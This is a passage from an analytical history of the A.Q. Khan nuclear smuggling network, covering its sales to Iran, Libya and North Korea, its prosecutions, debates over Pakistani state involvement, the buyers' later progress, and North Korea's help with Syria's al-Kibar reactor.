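In the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory began replacing its first centrifuge model, the P-1, with the faster P-2, which left it with surplus P-1 machines and parts. Khan also reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services apparently missed the change because they believed he was working only for Pakistan.

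The European suppliers had their own reasons to look for new customers. They had already made money from Pakistan, and Corera thinks they drove some of the early selling themselves.

The IISS treats a deal with Iran in 1987 as the network's first known export. Pollack (2012), in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, dates the first known offer to January 1984. Libyan officials later said that Khan met them that month, explained the technology and offered to sell it. They declined because they thought the technology was too difficult for them.

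### Two deals with Iran

Iran first asked the Pakistani government for help. General Zia told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians but give them nothing substantial, according to his aides. The two countries signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1987, and Iran looked elsewhere for enrichment technology.

Iran found Khan's partners in Dubai that year. The sellers included S. Mohamed Farouq, an Indian-born computer dealer, and his Sri Lankan nephew, B. S. A. Tahir. Khan was not there when they offered a handwritten, one-page list of items, which ranged from a sample centrifuge to materials for 2,000 machines, at prices from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. Iran bought some of the items for about $3 million and planned to find others itself, using supplier information that Khan had provided. Corera reports that Khan received less than a quarter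 of the money.

At that meeting or later, Iran also received a 15-page document on casting uranium metal, a step in making weapon components. Iran told the IAEA that it had not asked for the document, which the IISS finds hard to reconcile with the network's practice of selling from a price list. The IAEA reported no evidence that Iran had used the document.

Iran struggled to make progress on its own and agreed to a larger deal in 1993–94. It paid an initial $3 million and admitted receiving parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges, along with drawings of the P-2. Iranian merchant ships carried the first deliveries in early 1994. Iran acknowledged meeting the network 13 more times between 1994 and 1999. Outsiders have not established the total price, or whether Iran received more than it admitted.

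### Offers that came to nothing

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man claiming to represent Khan approached Iraqi intelligence. He offered a bomb design, help with enrichment, and European goods supplied through a company in Dubai. The IISS gives the price as $5 million in advance plus a 10% commission on purchases, while Pollack reports $150 million for a bomb in about three years. The smaller figure may have been only a first payment.

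The documents show that Iraq was interested in Khan's offer, although accounts often say it turned him down. Iraqi nuclear officials feared a sting operation but still advised the intelligence service to get a sample, as Albright and Hinderstein (2006) explain in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*. The Gulf War began three months later. Former leaders of the Iraqi program insisted that no sample arrived.

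Egypt reportedly refused an offer too. Pakistani investigators found that Khan's middlemen had approached Syria but delivered nothing. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, said he had rejected a written offer in early 2001. A South African indictment describes an unnamed client who turned down centrifuge technology in 1988–90 because it was stolen property. These refusals are hard to verify, since a government that had bought something would have good reason to claim it had refused.

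### North Korea and the missile trade

Khan's dealings with North Korea grew out of an official arms trade. Pakistan wanted a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead into India, but American sanctions and Western export controls had closed off most other sellers. In November 1995 Pakistan apparently agreed to buy 12 to 25 No-dong missiles from North Korea. Khan's laboratory was responsible for that type of missile, and he visited North Korea at least 13 times.

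In the late 1990s North Korea received centrifuges as well. General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's ruler from 1999 to 2008, wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had sent "nearly two dozen" P-1 and P-2 machines, though Musharraf had said "probably a dozen" a year earlier. North Korean specialists also received coaching and visited secret centrifuge plants. Khan's foreign partners seem to have played no part, except perhaps by selling components directly to North Korea.

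Many analysts assume that Pakistan paid for the missiles partly with centrifuges. A senior North Korean defector said that the two governments agreed to this trade in 1996, when Pakistan had only enough foreign currency for three weeks of imports. Pakistan insists that it paid $210 million in cash. The IISS thinks Pakistan could have afforded this sum, which is roughly in line with the price of similar missiles. But it also notes that no evidence has surfaced that North Korea paid Khan, although Pakistan would gain by publishing such evidence.

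### Libya orders a whole plant

Libya returned to Khan in 1989 and reached a deal in 1991, but UN sanctions blocked delivery the next year, according to Pollack. In 1997 Libya's intelligence chief met Khan and Tahir in Istanbul and tried again. This time Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant, although it had almost no nuclear industry.

The network first supplied Libya with 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. In 2000 it sent two P-2 machines as samples, and Libya ordered 10,000 more. Each had about 100 parts, so the order required roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the finished plant could have produced enough uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Libya also ordered a workshop for making its own centrifuges. It ordered 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride gas but received less than 2 tonnes, probably from North Korea or Pakistan.

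In late 2001 or early 2002 the network added the Chinese weapon design that Pakistan had received two decades before to what it was supplying Libya. The design was about 95% complete. Libya called it a "bonus", although the IISS also gives a price of $20–50 million.

American officials estimate that Libya paid at least $100 million in all. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, recalled that when the Americans mentioned this figure the Libyans said they thought it was $200 million, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023).

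### Who did what, and for how much

The IISS counts at least 30 companies and middlemen in the network and perhaps 50 active individuals. They had no formal chain of command. Some worked with Khan on one deal and independently on the next, and several also supplied Iraq. For the Libyan order, the work was spread across several countries:

| Place | Main participants | Role | Reported reward |
|---|---|---|---|
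| Pakistan | Khan and colleagues at his laboratory | Designs, used centrifuges, contact with buyers | Unknown; investigators found $8 million in Khan's bank accounts |
| Dubai | Tahir and his companies | Coordination, finance, storage, shipping | Unknown |
| Malaysia | Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) | Fourteen types of centrifuge part | Contract worth $3.5 million or $13 million |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser, Daniel Geiges, Johan Meyer | Pipework to carry gas in and out of the centrifuges | System valued at $33 million |
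| Turkey | Two electrical companies | Motors and power supplies | Unknown |
| Switzerland and Germany | Gotthard Lerch, the Tinner family | Technical help, equipment and contacts | Prosecutors alleged that Lerch received $36 million, half of it profit |

The two prices for the Malaysian contract come from the IISS and Laufer, respectively. Khan's $8 million may not all have come from exports, because Pakistani investigators also suspected him of taking kickbacks on purchases for his laboratory.

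Dubai was the network's hub. Most of the items found in Libya had passed through it, some more than once. Tahir had taken over his uncle's business there, arranged the Malaysian production and handled much of the money. The network's loose structure made it hard to map, but it relied heavily on Tahir and the port of Dubai for the Libyan order.

Many participants knew only their own part of the work. SCOPE's managers said they thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian investigators cleared them. The factory was responsible for about 15% of the components meant for Libya, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*.

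Other suppliers knew more and justified their involvement. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) discusses the journalist Steve Coll's interviews with two of them. Geiges, a Swiss engineer, said that he was three years from retirement and feared losing his job and part of his pension if he spoke up. Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had long supplied Pakistan, argued that the world was safer if everyone had "a big stick". Griffin has denied wrongdoing, and by 2007 nobody had charged him. Perkovich concludes that greed was the main motive for most of Khan's partners.

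Khan's own motives are harder to explain. Corera thinks Khan could have become rich from Pakistan's purchases alone, and that he resented a system in which a few countries kept the bomb for themselves. Pollack emphasizes his need for admiration. Some of the money from Iran and Libya went to schools and charities, and many buildings in Pakistan carried his name. Khan told interrogators that more nuclear states would draw Western attention away from Pakistan. He also said he was helping Muslims, but that does not explain his sales to North Korea.

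### Inside the network

By 2000, American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. RUSI reports that Western services had informants inside it by 2003. Friedrich Tinner's two sons worked with the network, and at least one of them cooperated with the CIA.

The British and American governments knew about the trade but not how to end it. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda after September 2001. Officials also worried about how to stop every supplier at once. According to Corera, they considered sabotaging factories in Malaysia but rejected the idea.

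The intelligence services learned more by waiting, but the network kept delivering. Libya received most of its uranium gas in February 2001 and the weapon design within about a year of that. Shipments from Malaysia began in December 2002. Nobody has shown how many of these deliveries the services knew about in time to stop them.

The network came under pressure in 2003. IAEA inspectors visited Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in February, and a British inspector who had worked at Urenco recognized the centrifuges. Inspectors later found traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment. Iran had claimed to have built the machines itself, but it now admitted that they came from abroad.

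Libya had contacted British intelligence in mid-March about giving up its weapons programs in return for better relations, but it was slow to admit how much it had bought. On 4 October the German-owned cargo ship BBC China was diverted to the Italian port of Taranto on its way from Dubai to Tripoli. American and Italian authorities there removed five containers of Malaysian centrifuge parts. Laufer estimates that the cargo held enough components for 1,000 centrifuges.

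Talks with Libya had begun before the seizure, which made further concealment much harder. Libya publicly renounced its weapons programs on 19 December. The searchers missed Turkish-made parts on the same ship. Those parts reached Libya and came to light only when the Libyans reported them in March 2004.

### Confession and pardon

Tenet showed Musharraf evidence against Khan in New York on 24 September 2003, before the seizure. Another chapter of the IISS dossier, *end of aq network*, describes the investigation that followed. Pakistan's main intelligence agency, the ISI, intercepted two letters in which Khan asked Iran not to tell the IAEA anything new. He advised the Iranians to blame people who were dead, and he used the same tactic when Musharraf questioned him.

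In early 2004 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, warned Musharraf that Washington would soon make its evidence public. Musharraf dismissed Khan as an adviser on 31 January and placed him under house arrest. On 4 February Khan confessed on television, in English. *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004) quotes him as saying that the activities were "invariably initiated at my behest". Khan added that the government had never authorized them. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, on conditions that were not fully explained.

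Pakistan had legal and political reasons not to put Khan on trial. It had not joined the NPT and had no export control law under which to charge him. A trial could also have exposed military secrets and angered the many Pakistanis who admired him. Pakistani investigators questioned at least 26 people, but as far as is known none was prosecuted. Foreign governments and the IAEA could only send written questions for Khan to answer.

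### Light penalties abroad

Courts outside Pakistan did little more. By March 2007, according to the IISS, the results included:

- **Netherlands:** Henk Slebos, a longtime supplier, received a one-year sentence for exports to Pakistan and served four months. He and his companies paid fines of €197,500.
- **Britain:** Abu Siddiqui, who had shipped equipment to Khan's laboratory, received a suspended sentence and a £6,000 fine.
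- **Germany:** Rainer Vollmerich received seven years and three months for supplying Pakistan, the heaviest sentence given to any associate. Lerch's trial had collapsed on procedural grounds, though prosecutors expected to resume it.
- **South Africa:** Prosecutors dropped the charges against Meyer, who apparently agreed to testify against Wisser and Geiges.
- **Malaysia:** The government detained Tahir without trial in 2004 and later moved him to house arrest.

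The Dutch and British sentences, and Vollmerich's, were for helping with Pakistan's purchases, not for the later sales to Iran or Libya. Prosecutors often had intelligence they could not use in court. In the Slebos case, judges excluded evidence because Dutch intelligence officers had taken part in the searches. The IISS adds that most countries did not treat export violations as serious crimes, and warns that sentences like these would not deter another network.

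### Missing files and a fourth customer

Inspectors could remove centrifuges from Libya but could not be sure of recovering every copy of the designs. The network had given Libya its centrifuge drawings on compact discs. Its Dubai office had reportedly scanned the weapon design too, and Urs Tinner, one of Friedrich's sons, admitted having bomb plans he had received from Tahir. Investigators could not establish who else had copies. Albright and Hinderstein warned in 2006 that such files were easy to copy and hide, and could become the core of a future network.

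After the BBC China seizure, members of the network began destroying evidence and disposing of stock. At least a handful of complete P-2 centrifuges vanished from Dubai, along with rotors and precision tools. Some members said they had destroyed the machines, but the IISS thinks it more likely that they hid or sold them.

Inspectors could not trace some recorded shipments, which encouraged speculation about another buyer. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA investigation, told Pollack that members of the network used to refer to "the fourth customer" without naming it. Most suspicion fell on the Middle East, but investigators found no solid evidence of a sale there.

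Pollack proposes that Khan's network sold to India, Pakistan's main enemy. India's newer centrifuges closely resembled the P-2, and Wisser, who had worked for the network, supplied equipment to India's enrichment program from the late 1980s. Musharraf also wrote that India's program might have roots in the Dubai network. Pollack argues that Khan could have justified selling to India because it already had plutonium for weapons and, in Khan's view, a poor enrichment program.

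This evidence makes a leak to India plausible, but it does not show that Khan approved one. Wisser and other suppliers also did business on their own and may have had access to the designs. India was advertising openly for manufacturers of centrifuge parts, so it is not an obvious destination for the finished components that went missing. Any leak may be unrelated to the missing shipments.

### Rogue trader, state policy or a divided state

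Khan's testimony cannot establish who was responsible because his accounts conflict. In a letter to his wife in December 2003, he wrote that one top general had asked him to help Iran and that another had accepted $3 million from North Korea. Two months later, he took sole responsibility on television. After Musharraf lost power, Khan said officials had written the confession for him, and he later blamed his foreign partners.

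The sale to North Korea best supports Kroenig's decision to count all three sales as state assistance. Pakistani military aircraft probably carried some of the equipment, and senior officers managed the missile trade that accompanied it. The IISS doubts that Khan would have traded centrifuges without the army's approval, but the official missile deal does not prove that the nuclear deal was also official.

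The case that the Pakistani state was involved in the sales to Iran is weaker. General Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, wanted an alliance with Iran, and two American officials said he had threatened to give it nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Beg denies authorizing any transfer. The first sale came before Beg became army chief, after Zia had refused to help, and the second came after Beg had left the post. The IISS found no evidence of a clear order to Khan.

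The sale to Libya looks most like a private deal. Pakistan had no alliance with Libya in 1997, most of the parts came from other countries, and much of the work happened after Khan lost control of his laboratory. The offer to Iraq is also hard to explain as state policy, because Khan's partners had already sold to Iran, Iraq's enemy.

Wellerstein objects to Kroenig that a sum too small to matter to a state can still tempt an individual, and the Libyan contract is an example. The contract's $100 million, spread over the six years from 1997 to 2003, comes to about $17 million a year. That was less than 1% of Pakistan's defense budget of around $3 billion, but it was a fortune for the people who shared it. Wellerstein also doubts that a country as divided as Pakistan had a single strategic logic.

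Clary uses a similar comparison to argue that Khan was "largely a free actor". In an excerpt published by Dawn, he writes that the dangers to Pakistan were too great and the benefits too small for the state to take part, while the money turned up in private bank accounts. This is persuasive for Libya but less so for North Korea, which supplied missiles that Pakistan badly wanted. The argument also assumes that officials weighed the interests of the whole country, but a general or minister could also have profited personally.

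Pakistani officials had many chances to intervene. In 1989 the ISI told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan that A. Q. Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai, and the president warned A. Q. Khan to avoid the ISI. The army chief ordered an audit of Khan's laboratory in 1996, but political leaders soon dropped it. Another inquiry in 1998 produced hundreds of pages on his finances, but officials took no action. In 2000 the ISI searched a plane that his laboratory had chartered to North Korea but found nothing, apparently because someone had warned him.

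Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in March 2001, after Khan refused to explain a planned secret flight to Iran. Khan still received a government post with the rank of minister, and he went on supplying Libya from Dubai. Whether or not officials approved of his sales, they had reasons to ignore them, because they needed his suppliers for Pakistan's own program and any serious inquiry risked exposing it. An Indian article, *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A.Q. Khan Network Case*, argues that Pakistan ended its investigation in 2006 with the role of state agencies still hidden.

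The IISS places Khan's deals on a spectrum, from state-authorized buying for Pakistan to the Libyan contract, which the IISS considers almost entirely private. This fits the evidence better than a single verdict on all the deals. Applying it would also change Kroenig's data, because Pakistan is the supplier in three of his fourteen supplier–recipient pairs and only the North Korean pair has strong evidence of state approval.

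## What Libya, Iran and North Korea did with what they bought

Libya, Iran and North Korea bought much of the same centrifuge technology from Khan and his partners. Libya paid the highest price on record but never enriched any uranium. Iran took about twenty years to build a large working plant. North Korea already had plutonium when it bought its centrifuges, and about twelve years later it showed American visitors a modern enrichment plant.

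| | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First centrifuge deliveries | 1997 | 1987 | About 1998 |
| First large enrichment plant | None | Natanz, with about 3,000 centrifuges by November 2007 | Yongbyon, which visitors saw in November 2010 |
| Nuclear weapons | None | None known | First test in 2006, with plutonium |

### Ring or star

Scholars drew opposite lessons from the network soon after its exposure. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) warned that developing countries had begun to trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves. Their main example was Pakistan and North Korea's trade in centrifuges and missiles. If such countries also learned to make the goods themselves, they would no longer need European suppliers, and export controls on those suppliers would become "moot". Braun and Chyba expected this trade to make nuclear weapons cheaper and quicker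 to acquire, and to leave other governments less time to react.

Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, reviewed the buyers' technical progress and was less alarmed. He found that Iran, Libya and North Korea had not significantly shortened their development times and that they lacked tacit knowledge. He also described the trade as a star, with the buyers depending on a supplier at the hub, so stopping the hub would cut off every buyer, while stopping one buyer would leave the rest of the network in place. The hubs he meant were states such as Pakistan, not trading posts such as Dubai. He wanted the United States to influence these states with benefits, credible threats and clear red lines rather than try to overthrow their governments.

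The two sides disagreed about whether buying saved time and whether the buyers could eventually manage without the sellers. The three programs provide evidence on both points.

### Libya's boxes

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that inspectors concluded Libya's program was at an early stage, with no industrial-scale plant and no enriched uranium of its own. Libya had failed to report imports of uranium hexafluoride in 1985, 2000 and 2001, so it had some of this gas long before Khan's first delivery.

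Libya assembled a cascade of tens of connected centrifuges. Huband, Khalaf and Fidler (2004) reported in the Financial Times that the Libyans tested it without nuclear material, then took it apart and packed it in boxes. Libya also had equipment for making uranium hexafluoride, but some parts were missing. The Los Angeles Times' *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid* quotes a harsher judgment, that the Libyans could not get the centrifuges they had bought to work. Both accounts could be true if the test went badly, or if "working" means enriching uranium.

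Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on some of the Libyan machines. The Arms Control Association reported that Libya had apparently not tested its centrifuges with nuclear material, which suggests that the traces arrived with second-hand equipment. Libya had also ordered components that never arrived. A State Department official thought the suppliers might have cheated the Libyans, the goods might have gone back, or someone else might have them.

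Libyan officials disagreed about how close they had been to a bomb. Political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed them in 2005 and 2006 and reports their answers in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Some said there had not been much of a program. Others, including its last director and a son of Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, said the program had been five years from the threshold of a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer calls that estimate unrealistic but thinks senior officials may have believed it. They also felt Libya had received too little for giving up the program, which gave them a reason to exaggerate its value.

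Libya also had little time to use what it bought. UN sanctions delayed its first order, and parts for the large plant only began to arrive in the program's last year. Libya made little use of the first small deliveries, but this does not show what it would have done with the whole plant.

### A state that could not absorb the technology

Libya's earlier record suggests that it did very little with what it bought. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, writes that Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without results. She blames the way Gaddafi ruled. Dictators who concentrate power weaken the institutions that might challenge them, but a nuclear program needs such institutions to plan the work, manage it and check whether it is succeeding. Gaddafi had dismantled most of Libya's in the 1970s.

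Libya's problems were often mundane. Scientists did not come to work, and the government could not easily dismiss them because Libya had so few. It hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during Libya's conflict with Egypt in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Telephones, photocopiers and expensive laboratory equipment broke, and nobody knew how to repair them. Staff left other equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady power supply would damage it. The pipes of a Soviet-supplied research reactor clogged with sand because the Libyans could not filter the cooling water.

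More equipment would not have solved these problems. Dennis notes that Gaddafi had already bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could use. A complete bomb-making complex would have left Libya dependent on its supplier for every skill needed to run it.

Personal rule cannot fully explain Libya's failure, because Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq in a similar way and came much closer to a weapon. Saddam had built an oversized state whose competing agencies wasted time on quarrels, but it had engineers and managers who could use foreign equipment. Libya had very few such people. After a reorganization in 1987 and purchases from Germany and other countries, the Iraqi program began to make progress. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would probably have produced a weapon in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

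Libya may also have wanted the bomb less than its spending suggests. In a later essay, Montgomery raises the possibility that the program was partly a bargaining chip, and Libya did offer to discuss it with the United States in the 1990s. But Libya placed its largest order after that decade, and some officials wanted nuclear weapons to pursue a more radical foreign policy. Gaddafi may have kept open the options of building a bomb and trading the program away.

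### Iran's twenty years

Iran bought its first centrifuge technology in 1987 and received much larger deliveries from 1994. Braun and Chyba cite a report that it could assemble 500 working P-1 machines by 1995. Yet in February 2003 it had installed just over 100 of the 1,000 centrifuge casings planned for its pilot plant at Natanz. It first put uranium gas into a single centrifuge there that June and began testing a cascade of ten machines in August. It was also building halls next to the pilot plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, called it a mystery that Iran had taken so long.

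Part of the answer is tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) retells a story that the head of Iran's atomic energy organization told on television in April 2006. Many centrifuges had become unbalanced and "turned to powder", and the engineers could not see why. They eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands and leaving tiny amounts of sweat on them, a problem they solved with gloves.

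Carrigan estimates that Iran lost some machines and probably weeks of work because of the mistake. One such mistake cannot explain a delay of many years, though a long series of them might. Iran also suspended enrichment for most of the period from late 2003 to early 2006 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, so it needed less than the full twenty years to learn.

The program then grew quickly. In May 2006, Albright told the US Senate in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2006) that Iran was about to master a critical step in running centrifuges but still faced serious technical hurdles. By November 2007, IAEA inspectors counted about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran began enriching to 20% in February 2010. In Foreign Affairs in 2012, the political scientist Jacques Hymans noted that reaching even this level had taken 25 years, and argued that Iran might need a very long time to build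 a bomb or never manage it.

Iran had no known bomb in 2025, but it had clearly shown that it could enrich uranium. Under a 2015 agreement with six major powers, it had put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the next year. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material in mid-June 2025, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

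Iran had invested in its own scientists and engineers throughout. Carrigan argues that countries that build nuclear weapons almost always rely on their own scientists, many of whom first train abroad. South Africa, for example, sent five future laboratory heads to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites by 2003, while Western governments worried more about Russian scientists leaving for Iran. Dennis believes that Iran also brought in a former Soviet weapons specialist to teach one part of bomb-making.

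*Tacit Knowledge Networks and Nuclear Energy Aspirants* (Baxter, 2026) examines the same kind of connection in civil programs, using case studies from Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The attacks badly damaged the enrichment plants. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and Iran lost some of the tacit knowledge it had spent decades acquiring. In November 2025 the IAEA said it had not been able to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since the strikes. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

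Bombing destroys centrifuges more reliably than the ability to make them. Iran had been making its own for years and no longer needed shipments from Dubai. How much it can rebuild depends on which people, workshops and uranium survived, and on whether its enemies let it try. For a comparison with Libya and North Korea, Iran's position just before the bombing in June 2025 is a better guide to what it had learned than its position afterward, because the damage has little to do with the quality of Khan's goods.

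### North Korea's second route

North Korea began reprocessing plutonium at Yongbyon in 1989. Its reactors seem to follow a 1950s British design that it copied from published technical literature. In 1992 surface samples taken by IAEA inspectors showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. An agreement with the United States froze this work in October 1994, by which time the CIA thought North Korea had enough plutonium for at least two weapons.

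Centrifuges gave North Korea a way around the freeze and were easier to hide than a reactor. The country reportedly began receiving designs and components from Khan's laboratory in 1998, and by 2001 it was looking for parts for about 4,000 machines. Braun and Chyba estimated that a plant of that size could make enough highly enriched uranium for one or two weapons a year. North Korean agents bought British-made aluminum tubes from a German company, but governments tracked the shipment and stopped it in Egypt.

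Meanwhile, North Korea went back to producing plutonium. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and restarted its reactor the following March. American visitors in January 2004 saw that 8,000 used fuel rods were gone from their storage pond. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon, a plutonium bomb, in October 2006.

Outsiders first saw the enrichment program four years later, in November 2010, when North Korea showed a plant at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and two colleagues. Their hosts said it had 2,000 centrifuges and was already producing low-enriched uranium. Hecker could not confirm that it was running. He had expected a few small cascades and was astonished to find a large, modern hall. North Korea has since expanded the program. In September 2024 it published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, among rows of centrifuges. In June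 2025 the IAEA, which has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

North Korea probably did better than the other two because it started with more nuclear experience and learned more directly. It had already built and run a reactor and a reprocessing plant. It chose the better P-2 centrifuge and, according to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its specialists had also learned from Pakistanis in person, whereas Libya and Iran depended more on drawings, used machines and middlemen. One case is not enough to tell which of these advantages mattered most.

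### How help can slow a program

Montgomery argues that the network's help was worth little, and that foreign help can even delay a nuclear program. He makes the second argument in a 2013 book chapter, "Stop Helping Me", and again in the later essay.

After acquiring a technology, a buyer must put it to use, fit it into the rest of its program and then cope with other countries' responses. Success depends on what Montgomery calls absorption capacity, which includes money, industry, mature organizations and the freedom to experiment. Countries that lack it are often the most eager to buy, because they do not trust their own engineers and hope for a shortcut.

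The centrifuge design Khan sold was a poor shortcut. Urenco had abandoned it before he stole it, and his plans were incomplete, partly wrong and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine and reorganized its enrichment program around the stolen one. Montgomery cites an estimate by the nuclear scientist Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simple machines themselves took an average of two. Libya and Iran received the same difficult design. Iran recognized its faults but did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

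Buying also exposed the customers' nuclear programs. All the customers needed similar parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and they learned much about the programs when the supplier was discovered. Montgomery thinks this knowledge helped the people who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the computer worm Stuxnet.

The evidence that help delayed a program is strongest for Pakistan, which had an alternative project to abandon. It is weak for Libya, whose own centrifuge work had produced nothing in a decade, leaving no progress for Khan to delay. Montgomery's point about who seeks help also creates a problem for his argument, because if weak programs are the most likely to buy, buyers will tend to be slow even when the purchase speeds them up.

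Iran is the hardest case to judge. Albright and Hinderstein thought it unlikely that Iran would have got as far as it had by 2005 without Khan's network. Much of what Montgomery found is compatible with this. Iran was slower than a country with good engineers and a simple design, but it may still have been faster than it would have been alone. Nobody has shown that Iranian scientists dropped a better centrifuge project to copy Khan's.

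### Was the hub worth attacking?

Libya's case supports Montgomery's argument almost completely. The country's purchases saved it no visible time, and its supplies stopped when the network collapsed. The case also contradicts the idea that poor states were becoming independent of rich ones, because Libya's order relied heavily on European engineers and companies.

Iran's record supports Montgomery's argument up to about 2006 and Braun and Chyba's afterwards. Iran was slow to use what it had bought, but it learned to build centrifuges and no longer needed Khan by the time Pakistan arrested him. North Korea built its first bomb without the network's help, but its enrichment plant is very close to what Braun and Chyba feared. Export controls intercepted the aluminum tubes, and North Korea built the plant anyway. Montgomery describes the spread of centrifuges as a success for nonproliferation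 overall, because it slowed the programs and exposed them. That was easier to argue before Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and the argument has never fit North Korea well.

Attacking a hub therefore works best before the buyers have learned to manufacture for themselves. Washington waited too long to stop Iran or North Korea this way. The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again* criticizes the United States for making little attempt to break up a network whose leader it had tracked for more than two decades. Once American officials confronted Musharraf with their evidence, he removed Khan within about four months. The speed suggests Montgomery was right about how vulnerable a hub can be, though nobody knows whether the same pressure would have worked during the Afghan war in the 1980s.

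Some of Khan's customers also traded with each other. North Korea sold missiles to several of the same countries, and American officials suspected it of supplying Libya's uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors had not confirmed where the gas came from when they completed the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). If the suspicion was correct, one of Khan's customers had supplied another with nuclear material, and removing Pakistan would not have cut every connection.

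Khan would have been difficult to replace. Albright told a Carnegie Endowment (2010) audience that networks as wide as his are hard to organize and therefore rare. But it was mainly Libya that needed a wide network, because it wanted outsiders to make almost everything. North Korea bought far less, mostly from Khan's own laboratory, and achieved more with what it bought.

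## North Korea's reactor in Syria and the transfers feared today

While North Korea was buying centrifuges from Khan's laboratory, it was also helping Syria build a reactor. American intelligence officials believe construction began in about 2001 at al-Kibar, a remote site near the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before it started running. Bashar al-Assad's government always denied that the building was a reactor, and the IAEA could not confirm that it was one until September 2026, after Assad had lost power.

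### Six years of partial warnings

The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how slowly the evidence accumulated. By 2003 American analysts thought that contacts between North Korean nuclear personnel and senior Syrians, which had probably begun in 1997, were nuclear-related, but they did not know where the work was taking place. In 2005 they received signs of a joint project in Deir ez-Zor, and satellite images of the area showed a large building whose purpose they could not identify. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to disguise the building's shape.

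Photographs from inside the building settled the question in spring 2007. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) retells an account by David Makovsky, an American researcher, of how Israel got them. While Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's atomic energy commission, was at an IAEA meeting, agents of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, entered his Vienna home and copied the files on his computer. The Syrian general in charge of the project had been far more careful. He feared Israeli interception, so he sent his plans on paper by motorcycle courier.

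Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, but he preferred diplomacy. Israel thought it had about two months before the reactor started up, and it attacked alone.

### The evidence of North Korean help

The United States published its case on 24 April 2008. The reactor used gas for cooling and graphite to sustain the reaction, like the one at Yongbyon. American officials said only North Korea had built that type in the previous 35 years. They also described visits by senior staff from Yongbyon, purchases of equipment for Syria and a cargo that probably went from North Korea to the site in 2006. One photograph showed Othman in Syria with Chon Chibu, who ran the plant that made Yongbyon's reactor fuel.

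A reporter at the briefing objected that Syria might have copied the design without help, since it came from Calder Hall, a British reactor whose plans had been available for decades. North Korea had probably copied it that way itself. The officials replied that their evidence of cooperation covered a decade and did not depend on the design alone. In 2026, a former director of a Syrian military research center supported their account, telling the broadcaster Al Sharq that North Korea provided most of the expertise and design while Syria provided the site and security.

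Iran's part is much less certain. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman wrote that Iran paid for the reactor, but that American and Israeli intelligence disagreed about whether Iran knew what the money was for. Neither the IAEA nor the US government has confirmed an Iranian role.

### Denial and discovery

Syria blew up what was left of the building in October 2007 and buried the debris. *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* (Crail, 2008) reports that Assad called it "a military site under construction". IAEA samples from 2008 contained uranium particles. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the IAEA found their chemical composition inconsistent with that explanation. In 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council.

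Inspectors' access improved after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government agreed to unrestricted inspections in June 2025. That September, the IAEA reported that samples from one of three other suspected sites contained particles of processed natural uranium (Shetty, 2025).

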